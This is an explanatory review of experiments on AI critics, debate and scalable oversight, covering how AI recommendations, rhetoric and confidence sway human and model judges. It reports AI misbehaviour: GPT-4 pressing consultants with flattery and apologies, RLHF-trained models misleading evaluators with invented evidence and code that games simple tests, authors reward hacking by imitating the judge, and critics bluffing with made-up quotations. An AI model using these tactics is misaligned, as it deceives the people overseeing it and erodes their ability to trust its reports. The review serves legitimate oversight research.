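Adding reasons to GPT-4's recommendation made no detectable difference when it recommended passing a proposal or failing it on objective criteria. When it recommended failing a proposal on subjective criteria, a bare recommendation raised the rejection rate by 20.3 percentage points, and one with reasons raised it by 31.8 (p = 0.006 for the difference). Evaluators can settle whether there is evidence of a prototype by checking the application, whatever the AI system wrote. Nothing in the application settles whether a venture is good enough, so there is more room for argument. This fits debate theory, which requires a dispute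 to end at something the judge can check.

Experts were no better protected than the other evaluators, since reasons had much the same effect on rejections in both groups. The 72 experts were MIT Solve's staff, reviewers and affiliates, and the others were mostly students.

Evaluators also had little time, since an on-screen timer counted down from two and a half minutes for each proposal. In the working paper, Lane and colleagues use clicks on the page as a rough measure of how closely evaluators examined a proposal. Among those who received reasons for an objective failure, evaluators who clicked more were more likely to overrule GPT-4. This doesn't show that careful checking helps people reject a bad critique, because evaluators chose how much to click. Lane and colleagues suggest that some may have clicked more because they already disagreed and wanted evidence for their view.

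Without AI, evaluators had rejected only 24% of the proposals that GPT-4 recommended failing on subjective criteria, so its reasons pushed people towards a verdict that most would not have reached alone. The extra rejections were not necessarily mistakes, however, because evaluators working alone might have been too lenient. MIT Solve normally screens out about half of its applications. GPT-4's standard was strict partly by design, since the researchers chose a threshold intended to fail more than half of the proposals. They describe its exact level as somewhat arbitrary.

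There was no answer key, so the researchers used outside judges' ratings to measure the proposals' quality. According to the working paper, evaluators who saw only the AI's recommendations selected better proposals than those who also saw reasons or had no AI. The 2025 paper reports that both groups with AI did better than the group without it. The two versions differ on whether advice with reasons was better than no advice, but in both, adding reasons made evaluators follow the advice more often without improving the quality of their selections. According to the 2025 paper, reasons may also lead evaluators to reject more high-potential, unconventional proposals.

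A later analysis of the experiment counted wrong verdicts by comparing the evaluators' decisions with those of four experts. This evidence is second-hand. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a technology company's blog post from August 2026, reports that reasons reduced false acceptances but substantially increased false rejections, without giving a rate for either. It also reports that reasons cancelled out the improvement from recommendations alone. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, likewise reports that people who receive an AI's reasons may decide worse than those who receive only its recommendation.

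If the account is accurate, written reasons made evaluators stricter but no better at telling strong proposals from weak ones. Suppose 50 of 100 proposals deserve to advance. If written reasons lead an evaluator to reject five more weak proposals and five more strong ones, overall accuracy stays the same. The errors do more harm, though, because the competition's judges can still reject a weak proposal that passes the first screening, while a strong one that fails it is eliminated.

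Four experts can also be wrong about a venture's prospects, but this experiment comes closer than the tests on planted flaws to measuring how often a written critique causes a false rejection. No one who had read GPT-4's reasons defended the proposals to the evaluators, so the experiment can't show whether a rebuttal would have stopped the evaluators from rejecting strong proposals.

### Tests that start from an unfair verdict

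Researchers can also study false rejection by asking people to review a verdict that the researchers know is too harsh. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* describes a randomised experiment of this kind with more than 1,300 teachers. Although teachers are used to judging students' work, they were significantly less likely to correct an unfairly harsh grade when they believed that an AI system had given it. The experiment concerns trust in the source of a verdict rather than the persuasiveness of a written critique, but a reviewer who reads an AI critic's objections usually sees both the source and the critique.

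Experiments on headlines test the argument more directly. Danry and colleagues found that reasons can turn readers against a true headline. They also report, from 11,780 observations of 589 people, that deceptive explanations by AI systems were more persuasive than accurate and honest ones. But a headline is much shorter than a program or a proposal, and gives the reader almost nothing to check an explanation against. The explanations were also deliberately deceptive, whereas CriticGPT invented bugs without being asked to.

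### Weaker evidence from consultants and peer reviewers

The next two studies are too limited to establish how often critiques mislead people, but they show what can happen in more realistic work. In one, people were the critics and the AI system defended its own answer. Steven Randazzo, Kate Kellogg and colleagues studied 72 employees of Boston Consulting Group who used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictional company's clothing brands deserved investment. Walsh reports in *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* that the researchers logged 4,339 prompts and classified GPT-4's replies by persuasive tactic.

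When consultants questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 first produced more statistics to support it. If they persisted, its replies added apologies, flattery and promises of transparency, but the conclusion stayed the same. Further questions brought a wider mix of appeals to its credibility, logic and rapport with the user. A person with a valid objection could give up under this pressure and accept a wrong recommendation.

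Walsh doesn't report what share of the recommendations were wrong or what share of the consultants gave in. A model should also defend a correct answer against repeated questions, so the tactics alone don't prove that it misled anyone. Newer models may also respond differently to a challenge. The researchers recommend checking answers outside the conversation and using separate AI systems to criticise them. Those criticisms give the user more arguments to assess, some of which may also be wrong.

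The other study tested AI-assisted peer review on a single scientific paper. Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026), in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, chose a submission that a machine-learning conference had rejected in 2025 after its four reviewers disagreed. They recruited four new reviewers and gave each the same critique by ChatGPT-5.1, which listed strengths and weaknesses but contained no score. The new reviewers could consult the submission, and two did.

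The original reviewers scored the submission 3, 6, 6 and 8, and the new reviewers scored it 5, 5, 5 and 6. On the conference's scale, 5 is just below the threshold for acceptance and 6 is just above it. The number of reviewers in favour therefore fell from three to one, although the average score fell only from 5.75 to 5.25. Wang and colleagues suggest that the shared critique may have anchored the new reviewers near the borderline by giving them all the same points to consider.

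That explanation is plausible, but four different people might have given similar scores without any critique. The original reviewers had also revised their scores after hearing from the submission's authors, while the new ones heard no rebuttal. Nobody knows what score the submission deserved, and Wang and colleagues don't claim otherwise. The new reviewers' agreement isn't evidence that they were right, since they all relied on the same critique.

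The trial also tested whether a critique supports the score attached to it. ChatGPT-5.1 read the four original reviews without their scores and inferred the score for each. For the review that had given a 3, it inferred a 6, and it described the review as superficial, inaccurate and misguided. This gap alone doesn't show that the 3 was harsher than the reviewer's arguments justified, because the model never inferred a score lower than the original and gave the submission an 8 when rating it from its own critique. The people who read that critique gave no score above 6, so either they gave its list of weaknesses more weight than the model did or the model scores leniently.

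## Experiments that change how an argument sounds: confidence, length, jargon and order

A wrong critique may persuade a judge through its content, such as a misread passage that looks damning, or through its delivery. Most experiments can't separate the two, because an adviser who argues more fluently usually also picks better evidence. Researchers isolate delivery by giving different judges the same case in different words. If the verdicts differ by more than chance, the wording is responsible. This works only if the rewording doesn't change the evidence, which is hard to achieve.

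### Detective stories with a manipulated side

Liu and colleagues used this design in debates about four short detective stories with known culprits. One AI debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Each described the facts, made its accusation and then rebutted the other side. Neither could invent facts. The 369 judges had not read the stories. Each judge read one debate, named the suspect they thought was guilty and earned a small bonus if they were right.

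For each story, the researchers generated one plain debate and 16 versions in which one side used a manipulative technique in its accusation and rebuttal. That side accused the culprit in half of these versions and the innocent suspect in the other half, so the researchers could tell whether a technique helped judges find the truth or helped whichever side used it.

They tested four techniques. A debater using jargon described ordinary facts in professional-sounding terms. The instructions to the AI model gave the example "The witness presents a localized temporal inconsistency rather than a system-wide credibility failure," which means she got one time wrong. A debater using anchoring treated one early point as the standard for weighing everything else. The other two techniques were extra length and logical fallacies, such as a false choice between two explanations.

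On average, the techniques shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for extra length, but no single technique's effect was statistically significant. Only about 75 judges saw each technique, too few to detect an effect of this size reliably or to say which technique works best.

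The 8.6 points are an average over both speaking positions. Judges chose the first speaker's suspect 66.9% of the time when the first speaker used a technique and 49.7% when the second speaker did. Half of that gap is 8.6 points. In the plain debates, judges chose the first speaker's suspect 70.8% of the time. So a manipulative first speaker did no better than a plain one, while a manipulative second speaker won 50% of verdicts instead of 29%. Only 72 people judged the plain debates, so this difference is uncertain. If it is real, the first speaker may already have had an advantage that left little to gain from rhetoric.

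The manipulation didn't make judges less accurate overall. They were right about 51% of the time in both the plain and the manipulated debates, because the techniques helped the true side as often as the false one. In the notation used for the break-even point, suppose that a technique makes judges more likely to agree with an adviser by an amount d, whether or not the adviser is right. Then aR rises by d, aW falls by d, and accuracy changes by

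d(2p − 1)

Accuracy does not change when the adviser is right half the time. With d at 8.6 points, accuracy rises by about 7 points if the adviser is right nine times in ten, and falls by about 7 if the adviser is right one time in ten. A critic that attacks every text is right only one time in ten when one text in ten is flawed.

### What the rebuttals left unanswered

Every judge in the experiment read a rebuttal from the other side, and manipulative rhetoric still had an effect. No one judged a manipulated case without a rebuttal, so the experiment can't show how much the rebuttal reduced that effect.

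The rebuttals were also weaker than they could have been, because Liu and colleagues rewrote one side's argument but left the other side's turns exactly as they were in the plain debate. The opponent disputed the accusation but never pointed out that the jargon added nothing or that the two explanations offered were a false choice. A live opponent might have done so, which might have made the shift smaller.

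How the researchers selected debates probably made the effect larger. They showed each manipulated debate to six AI models and kept it only if at least one model changed its verdict towards the manipulated side and none changed the other way. Otherwise they generated a new version. The 8.6-point effect therefore comes from rhetoric that had already worked on at least one model. Khan and colleagues' advisers also used a model to help choose their most persuasive drafts, so this selection is less artificial than it may seem.

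Some of the techniques changed more than the delivery. The longer arguments contained an additional reason with supporting facts, so judges who found them more convincing may have been responding to that evidence. The fallacies changed the reasoning. Jargon comes closest to changing only the wording, and its estimated effect of 7.2 points could be due to chance. The evidence that delivery alone sways judges is therefore weaker than the combined result suggests.

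Liu and colleagues' debaters used each technique because they were told to, and did not adapt it to the reader. The researchers warn that arguments tailored to individual readers would leave even more room for manipulation, but they did not test this.

### Speaking first

Speaking order seemed to matter more than any of the techniques. Judges were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when that debater spoke second. In the plain debates, the figures were 75% and 32%.

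However, the researchers fixed the speaking order for each story, so the culprit's accuser always spoke first in two stories and second in the other two. The difference could arise because the two stories where the accuser spoke first were easier. Among judges who explained their verdicts, accuracy ranged from 72% on the easiest story to 29% on the hardest.

Readers of the full stories on a mystery website voted on who was guilty, and their votes count against this explanation. Liu and colleagues used the votes to choose a plausible innocent suspect for each story. Of the votes cast for the two suspects in each debate, the culprit received 84% and 53% in the two stories where the culprit's accuser spoke first, and 58% and 86% in the other two. Each pair thus contained one easy story and one hard one. But the judges saw only the facts that the debaters selected, so a story that is easy to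 solve in full could still be hard to judge from a debate. Showing each debate in both orders would settle the question.

If the advantage of speaking first is real, how an organisation presents critiques to its reviewers matters. A reviewer who opens an AI critic's objections before reading the text or the author's reply lets the critic speak first. Changing the order requires no extra work, so this is one of the easier safeguards to test.

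### Whether judges notice

After giving their verdicts, judges answered questions about bias, which the researchers defined as features of style or reasoning that might influence a verdict. Only 30% of those who had read a manipulated debate correctly identified the manipulated side, and 11% also identified the technique. Judges who identified the manipulated side had chosen it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges.

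Judges answered the questions after giving their verdict, so some may have called a side biased because they had already decided against it. The results therefore don't establish that people resist rhetoric once they notice it. Judges also had trouble telling whether a debate had been manipulated. About 55% reported bias in the manipulated debates, compared with 49% in the plain ones.

Judges who identified the manipulated side were hardly more accurate than those who didn't (52% against 51%). That side was telling the truth in half the debates, so discounting it loses about as many correct verdicts as it gains. A warning about manipulative language could make judges more sceptical without improving their verdicts. Familiarity with a technique didn't protect judges from it, and the most confident judges were right less than half the time.

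The judges' written explanations suggest that directing attention to the evidence may help more. Judges who relied mainly on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. Most of this difference comes from *The Diamond Necklace*, where the main physical clue is that the thief's pointed heels could have marked the bedroom carpet. In that story, 29 of the 34 judges who relied on physical evidence were right, but only 4 of the other 16 were. Many of those 16 focused on an innocent colonel's large coat pockets.

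In this story, though, citing the heel marks is nearly the same as naming the thief, so the comparison doesn't show that a reminder to look for physical evidence would have helped. Across all the stories, judges who relied on physical evidence still sided with the manipulated debater 69% of the time.

### How sure the adviser sounds

Liu and colleagues did not vary how certain the debaters claimed to be, but *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer after different opening phrases. The table lists a few of these phrases.

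| Opening phrase | How often people relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I believe it's" | 64% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I know it's" | 100% |

Adding "pretty" to "I'm sure" lowered reliance by 36 percentage points. All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgments per phrase, so small differences between phrases mean little. The overall pattern is clear, but these figures don't show whether such phrases help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

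*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested the effects of expressed certainty and length. In the main experiment on wording, 179 people read AI models' answers to exam and trivia questions and estimated the probability that each was right. The models, which included GPT-3.5, were right only about half to two-thirds of the time. The researchers had the models write nine versions of each explanation, combining three levels of certainty ("not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure") with three lengths. Different participants saw different versions of the same answer.

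Participants trusted an answer more when the model sounded more certain. They also trusted long explanations (typically 64 to 115 words) more than short ones (about 30 words), and short ones more than a bare statement of the answer and the model's certainty.

Steyvers and colleagues measured how well people could tell right answers from wrong ones by calculating the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. Participants scored 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statements, so the extra words increased their trust without helping them tell which answers were right.

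This experiment also did not fully separate wording from content. One question asked what two carts have in common immediately after they collide and stick together. The answer is their velocity, but when the researchers told GPT-3.5 to sound unsure, the output included a suggestion that the carts might be moving in different directions. A participant could have lost trust because of this reason for doubt, not just the uncertain tone. The bare statements avoid this problem because they give no reasons.

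*Fostering appropriate reliance on large language models* found a similar effect in an experiment with 308 people. Explanations made participants rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. Participants relied less on incorrect answers when the system provided sources or gave an inconsistent explanation, both of which, unlike a confident tone, give a reader something to check.

Stated confidence can still be useful if it reflects the model's internal confidence. The probabilities that the models assigned internally to their answers distinguished right from wrong fairly well, scoring about 0.75 to 0.78 on the same measure. When Steyvers and colleagues analysed only the cases in which the wording matched these probabilities, participants were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

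The participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, however. Most participants lacked the knowledge to replace an answer they distrusted. When participants did choose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. A reviewer who has to pass or reject a text has an easier choice, because distrusting a critic's only objection is already a reason to pass the text, so honest statements of confidence might help reviewers more than they helped these participants.

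### When a confident accusation meets resistance

An experiment on lie detection seems to contradict these results. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) asked 373 people to judge ten short accounts of events such as car accidents and missed deadlines, some of them deceptive. With each account, participants saw the verdict of a fictitious AI lie detector on a scale from −50 (certainly a lie) to +50 (certainly true), then gave their own verdict on the same scale. The researchers set the detector's accuracy at 89% for some participants and 54% for others.

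When the detector called an account a lie, participants' verdicts were on average 19 points closer to "true" than the detector's, but when it called an account true, they were only about 5 points closer to "lie". The gap between participants and the detector also widened as the detector became more confident in its accusations. Loconte and colleagues conclude that people are less likely to accept an accusation when the AI is highly confident.

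That conclusion goes further than the measure allows. Suppose a judge always moves halfway from 0, the middle of the scale, to the detector's score. If the detector gives −10, the judge gives −5, and the gap is 5 points. If the detector gives −40, the judge gives −20, and the gap is 20 points. The gap has grown even though the judge found the more confident accusation more convincing.

The researchers also analysed the size of the gap regardless of its direction. It grew with the detector's confidence when the detector called an account a lie, but not when it called an account true, so the scale alone doesn't explain the result. A general tendency to believe people could explain it, because a judge who leans towards believing every account will be furthest from the detector when it is surest of a lie, even if its confidence doesn't make the judge distrust it more.

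The difference between the two kinds of verdict is more convincing than the claim that confidence backfires. The detector's verdicts averaged about 25 points from the middle of the scale. A rough calculation therefore puts participants at about −5 after an accusation, which is close to undecided, and about +20 after a verdict of truth, which means they were fairly sure the account was true.

This caution hurt participants' performance when they had the more accurate detector. They scored 0.76 on the measure that Steyvers and colleagues used, while the detector alone scored 0.90. With the less accurate detector, participants did about as well as the detector alone.

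Loconte and colleagues offer several reasons why people might resist an accusation. According to truth-default theory, people assume that others are honest unless something makes them suspicious, and a high confidence figure may not be enough to do that. Wrongly calling someone a liar also has bad social consequences. Participants who thought they were better than the detector at spotting lies tended to depart further from its verdicts. People who ask an AI system a trivia question usually lack that confidence in their own judgment, and they don't accuse anyone by accepting its answer.

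These reasons apply to some critiques more than others. A critic who reports a bug in a program is mostly supplying information, and a reviewer can accept the report without thinking badly of the programmer. A critic who says that an author has misled readers comes closer to accusing the author of lying. In Lane and colleagues' experiment, evaluators readily followed GPT-4's recommendations to fail a proposal, but rejecting proposals was part of their task and didn't imply that the applicants were dishonest.

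People may also be more likely to accept an accusation if they asked for it. Loconte and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by von Schenk and colleagues in which people were more willing to accuse others when a lie-detection algorithm was available. Those who chose to see its predictions were more likely to follow its accusations than those who saw them automatically. A reviewer who requests an AI critique resembles the people who chose to see the predictions.

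Loconte and colleagues' detector also gave no reasons for its verdicts. Danry and colleagues found that reasons make a false verdict on a true headline more convincing, so a fluent explanation might overcome some of the resistance to an accusation. A test of this would need to give judges the same false critique with or without reasons, worded either as a report of an error or as a charge of dishonesty.

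## Training studies: what advisers learn when they are rewarded for convincing the judge

Most of the AI advisers in the experiments so far were general-purpose models. Even Khan and colleagues, who wanted persuasive advisers, mainly selected the best of several drafts and left the models unchanged. Training pushes a model toward persuasion more strongly than selecting drafts does. If a developer rewards a model whenever the judge agrees with it, the model becomes more likely to repeat arguments that convinced the judge, whether they were true or false.

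The notation from the break-even point shows what such an adviser stands to gain. Let W be the share of cases in which the judge sides with a lone adviser:

W = p·aR + (1 − p)·(1 − aW)

The adviser can raise W by arguing better, which makes the judge more accurate when the adviser is right and less accurate when it is wrong. Suppose a critic attacks every text, one text in ten is flawed, and the judge has the invented values aR = 0.90 and aW = 0.60. W would rise by 1 percentage point if the critic's true critiques always succeeded, and by 54 points if its false critiques always did. How quickly a model learns to mislead also depends on how hard that is compared with finding real flaws. A developer could avoid the problem by rewarding only accurate critiques, but developers rely on judges because they often don't know which critiques are accurate.

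### People checking the work of trained models

Two studies from 2024 trained models and then had people check the results. The models are now far out of date. They defended their own answers instead of criticising someone else's, so the studies mainly concern false acceptances.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained small models to answer questions about the QuALITY stories and to write programs. They then paid 45 people to check the models' outputs from before and after training. For each story question, evaluators had three minutes with the story, the model's answer and its argument. For each program, they had ten minutes and could run their own tests.

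An automatic scorer replaced human evaluators during training. For the stories, the scorer was a model trained either on human verdicts about similar answers or on people's general preferences between chatbot replies. For the programs, it checked only whether the code passed the two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests.

Training hardly changed how often the outputs were correct, but people approved more of them. The false acceptance rates in the table cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

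| Task and scorer | False acceptance rate, before and after | All wrong verdicts, before and after | Change in approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, verdicts on similar answers | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% | +6.0 points |
| Stories, general preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% | +9.4 points |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% | +14.3 points |

With the first scorer, evaluators ended up doing worse than if they had guessed between the two answers.

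The last two columns also allow a rough estimate of the increase in false rejections. Both kinds of mistake raise the error rate, but false acceptances raise the approval rate and false rejections lower it. If the outputs were equally accurate before and after training, subtracting the change in approval rate from the change in error rate and halving the result gives the increase in false rejections as a share of all outputs. This is about five points for the first scorer and close to zero for the other two. Most of the additional errors were therefore false acceptances, as expected when a model defends its own work.

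Before training, the models' arguments for wrong answers were often easy to see through. Some began by supporting one answer and ended by supporting the other. After training, the arguments were more consistent and the invented evidence was more convincing. The wrong programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, which these programs often passed. One program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set.

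Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that faults in the training set-up caused much of this. The stories average about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), but the software cut them to fewer than 500 before the model saw them. GPT-4o rated the remaining text as insufficient to answer the question in 86% to 88% of cases. The scorer didn't see the story, so it could reward answers only for sounding right. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly.

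When Chandna and colleagues gave both the model and the scorer the full story, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. They also used a newer model and let it reason before answering, but when they kept those changes and shortened the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance. They tested only the scorer based on general preferences and did not repeat the human evaluation. Chandna and colleagues report that Wen and colleagues consider it part of the design that the scorer sees limited information, since the judges in Khan and colleagues' experiment couldn't read the stories either. However, those judges saw quotations that software had checked.

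Despite the criticism, the human results still measure how people respond to convincing wrong answers. The criticism greatly weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF produces such answers, though Chandna and colleagues still consider it plausible. The faulty set-up is also informative, because a developer could easily repeat it by training a critic with a scorer that can't see the documents the critiques depend on.

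In the other study, the scorer also kept learning. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) wanted to make solutions to grade-school maths problems easier to check. The scorer, a small model called the verifier, learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones. Another model, the prover, wrote the solutions in one of two roles. In the helpful role, it was trained to write correct solutions that the verifier would accept, and in the sneaky role, to write wrong ones that the verifier would accept. Each time the verifier learned to spot a trick, the sneaky prover had to find a new one.

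According to The Decoder, a technology news site, people made nearly twice as many errors when they checked solutions from a model trained only for correctness as when they checked solutions produced by the new method. The same training also produced the sneaky prover, whose subtly wrong solutions confused human evaluators, according to a summary by OpenAI, where the researchers worked.

This method needs an answer key to train the verifier. The helpful prover also solved fewer problems correctly than a model trained only for correctness. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, propose training one model to solve the problems and a second to rewrite its solutions so they are easier to check.

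### Debaters trained against a model judge

The remaining studies used AI models as judges, so they show what training does to an adviser but not how people would respond to that adviser. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* trained Llama 3 8B, a small model, to debate copies of itself about the QuALITY stories. The judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo, could not read the stories. At first, it agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time, although half the consultants were wrong. The researchers therefore trained it on human verdicts from the earlier experiments, which made its confidence more realistic.

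To train the debater, the researchers compared pairs of speeches, y₀ and y₁, for the same side of the same debate. The target probability of preferring the first was

P(y₀ over y₁) = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(r(y₀) − r(y₁))))

where r is how confident the judge was expected to be in the debater's side after the speech, and γ is a number set by the researchers. The formula does not include which answer is correct, so a speech for the wrong answer earned as much as an equally convincing speech for the right one.

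Even so, debate training raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points (p < 10⁻⁶). Training consultants to persuade the judge brought no such improvement in ordinary (single) consultancy, double consultancy or ensembled consultancy, in which the judge assessed a consultant for each answer separately and the researchers averaged the results.

Double consultancy closed most of the accuracy gap between single consultancy and debate, so most of debate's advantage came from letting the judge compare a case for each answer. The debaters' replies to each other explain at most the rest. They may explain less, because the consultants were trained to win alone, and the researchers found signs that debate training produces stronger arguments. However, as the advisers became more persuasive, the judge's accuracy improved in debate but not in double consultancy. Having an opponent may therefore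 affect what an adviser learns during training more than it affects any single verdict.

A published debate between two copies of the fully trained model suggests why the replies added little. Each debater begins its second speech by claiming that the other has misinterpreted a character's words. Any debater can make this accusation, and a judge who can't read the story has trouble telling whether it is justified.

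### A critic that is free to agree

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, from May 2026, measures the accuracy of verdicts that a developer could use as rewards, though it involves no training. The judge sees the whole problem, either a programming task or a visual puzzle, and a stronger model's answer. In consultancy, that model also defends its answer. In debate, a critic says whether it agrees with the answer, and the two exchange arguments.

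The researchers tested five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge. In three of them, the rate of false acceptances was 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points lower in debate than in consultancy, while the rate of false rejections stayed about the same. In the other two, debate had no detectable benefit. On the puzzles, a one-sided defence had helped judges recognise right answers but had also led them to accept more wrong ones.

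The next table compares judges who saw only the answer with judges who also saw the critic's opening statement. It shows the change, in percentage points, in how often they accepted right and wrong answers.

| Stronger model and judge | Task | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | +1.8 | −35.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +12.3 | −20.5 |
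| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +33.3 | +8.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programs | +0.9 | +4.5 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programs | +3.4 | −0.6 |

The critic did not make the judge reject more right answers in any pairing. Opus 4.5 had accepted too few right answers, and the critic mostly corrected that. These critics could agree with an answer and were not being trained to win, so nothing pushed them to object to right answers.

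Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic wrote. In a sample of correct verdicts, the judge, gpt-oss-20B, had worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic. With a critic, it did so in only 16% to 31% and mostly summarised the arguments in the rest. In a June 2026 update, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal add a set of maths problems and conclude that the judge must be above a certain level of capability for debate to help.

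In the three successful pairings, the rebuttals after the critic's opening made almost no difference. Judges gave the same verdict with and without them in 94% to 99% of cases. A second consultant didn't help either and, with the smallest judge, made the verdicts significantly worse. Double consultancy helped in the earlier experiment with stories, where the second consultant always argued for the other answer. Here each consultant defended its own answer, so both might defend the same mistake.

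Telling a judge to be sceptical can also backfire. The original instructions for the programming tasks told the judge to distrust the author's defence and to work through an example. The researchers looked at cases in which the author and the critic agreed that a program was correct but the judge rejected it after the full debate. The judge had often misled itself with an invented counterexample, sometimes because of an arithmetic mistake. With simpler instructions, verdicts in consultancy became more accurate, and debate's lead over consultancy on the researchers' combined measure of accuracy fell from 14.0 points to 7.3.

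### Training an author and a critic against each other

In August 2026, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a study that used a judge's verdicts to train both an author and a critic on difficult maths problems. RLAIF is RLHF with an AI judge instead of people, and reward hacking means getting high rewards without doing the task well.

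The model in training was similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a weaker model that stayed the same throughout. In the baseline, the model in training acted as the author and wrote a solution. The judge voted on it eight times, and the author's reward, r, was the share of votes in favour. In debate, the same model also acted as a critic, the judge read both the solution and the critique, and the critic received 1 − r. Each vote against a solution therefore raised the critic's reward, even when the solution was correct. The researchers used an answer key to measure accuracy. They used it as a reward only in a separate run, which showed roughly how well the model could do.

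In the baseline, the author's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. In debate, accuracy stayed near its peak for much longer, which matters to a developer who has no answer key and so can't tell when to stop training. Debate's peak accuracy on new problems was also slightly higher, at 74.7% against 72.6% for the baseline. Training with the answer key reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and that result.

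The comparison favours debate in one respect, because the author learned more slowly in debate, which could have delayed some of the reward hacking. For stability, Kenton and colleagues set the learning rate in debate to a quarter of the baseline's, and only about half of each batch trained the author. They also warn that their statistics overstate the certainty of the two-point difference, because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

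The baseline author learned crude tricks. When training was 30% complete, about 90% of its solutions contained text that imitated the judge or a critic. The debate author didn't learn to do this, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

The critic's behaviour is more relevant to false rejection. It learned to point out steps that the author really had skipped, but also to quibble over the wording of problems. The critic was instructed to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did, but by the end it rarely did because its reward depended on rejection. Without a word limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic won almost every case. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but also left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will probably lead the players to exploit the judge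 unless developers restrict them. They also cite concurrent work in which trained debaters came to do so.

In another test, the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. The critic then bluffed, making up quotations or falsely claiming that the author had misread the problem, and the judge was easily swayed. Letting the author reply made the judge's verdicts more accurate, and the author eventually solved almost as many problems as it had with the stronger judge and no rebuttal. Rebuttals had not helped with the stronger judge. Together with the May results, this suggests that rebuttals help most when the judge can't check a critique alone. The author's rebuttals were not well reasoned, however, since they relied on bold type, capital letters and accusations against the critic.

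The critic learned fairly well to tell right solutions from wrong ones when its reward was based on the answer key. But it improved only slowly when the researchers rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. They suspect this was because the judge was too inconsistent or too hard to persuade. They also found that persuasive tricks carried over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill did, possibly because a judge has the same weaknesses whatever the problem.

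The author sometimes improved even with a dishonest critic. When the researchers told the critic to mislead the weakened judge, it invented arithmetic errors and the judge accepted them, yet the author's accuracy rose about as much as with an ordinary critic. A developer who wants only a better author and discards the critic after training might accept this, but an organisation that wants the critic to review texts could not.

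### From model judges to people

None of these studies trained a critic and then had people judge its critiques. People might reject some tactics that fool a model judge, such as a solution that claims the judge is already convinced, and be fooled by others. Khan and colleagues found that model judges and people ranked advisers' persuasiveness differently, and in *Humans Correct Their Judgments*, debate helped people but few of the model judges.

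Researchers could test this directly by saving copies of a critic at several stages of training and having each copy criticise the same sound and flawed texts. Before seeing any critiques, experts would decide which texts were sound. Some judges would read only the text, some would also read a critique, and others would read the text, a critique and the author's reply. The results with model judges would transfer to people only if, as the critic's training continued, people's false rejections stayed level and people caught at least as many real flaws. Some texts would also need to have no checkable answer, because Kenton and colleagues think the most important open question is whether debate training works in such cases.

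Such a test would have to be larger than most of the human experiments so far. Detecting a rise in false rejections from 40% to 50% with 80% power takes about 390 independent verdicts on sound texts at each of the two stages compared. Measuring the effect both with and without a reply would take twice as many.

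## Reviewing long texts with a critic who supplies missing context

A text can mislead readers even if every claim in it is true. In an invented example, a council reports that injuries on Mill Road fell from 40 to 30 in the year after it installed speed cameras. Most readers will conclude that the cameras made the road safer. A fact-checker who compares both figures with police records will find them correct. But if injuries fell by a quarter on every road in the city that year, the cameras may have made no difference, and the report misleads by leaving this out.

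A reviewer who checks claims one by one will pass such a text, because no single claim is at fault. The council's sentence would be fair in a city where injuries on other roads had stayed the same. The reviewer therefore has to look outside the text, and can ask a critic what the text leaves out. The critic answers with a context critique, an argument that the text omits a fact that would change the reader's conclusion. The omission is material if a reasonable reader would in fact conclude something different. *Beware of deception* (2023), a paper on detecting half-truths, counts only intentional omissions. Intent matters for blaming an author, but readers form the same false belief whether the council hid the citywide figures or never looked them up.

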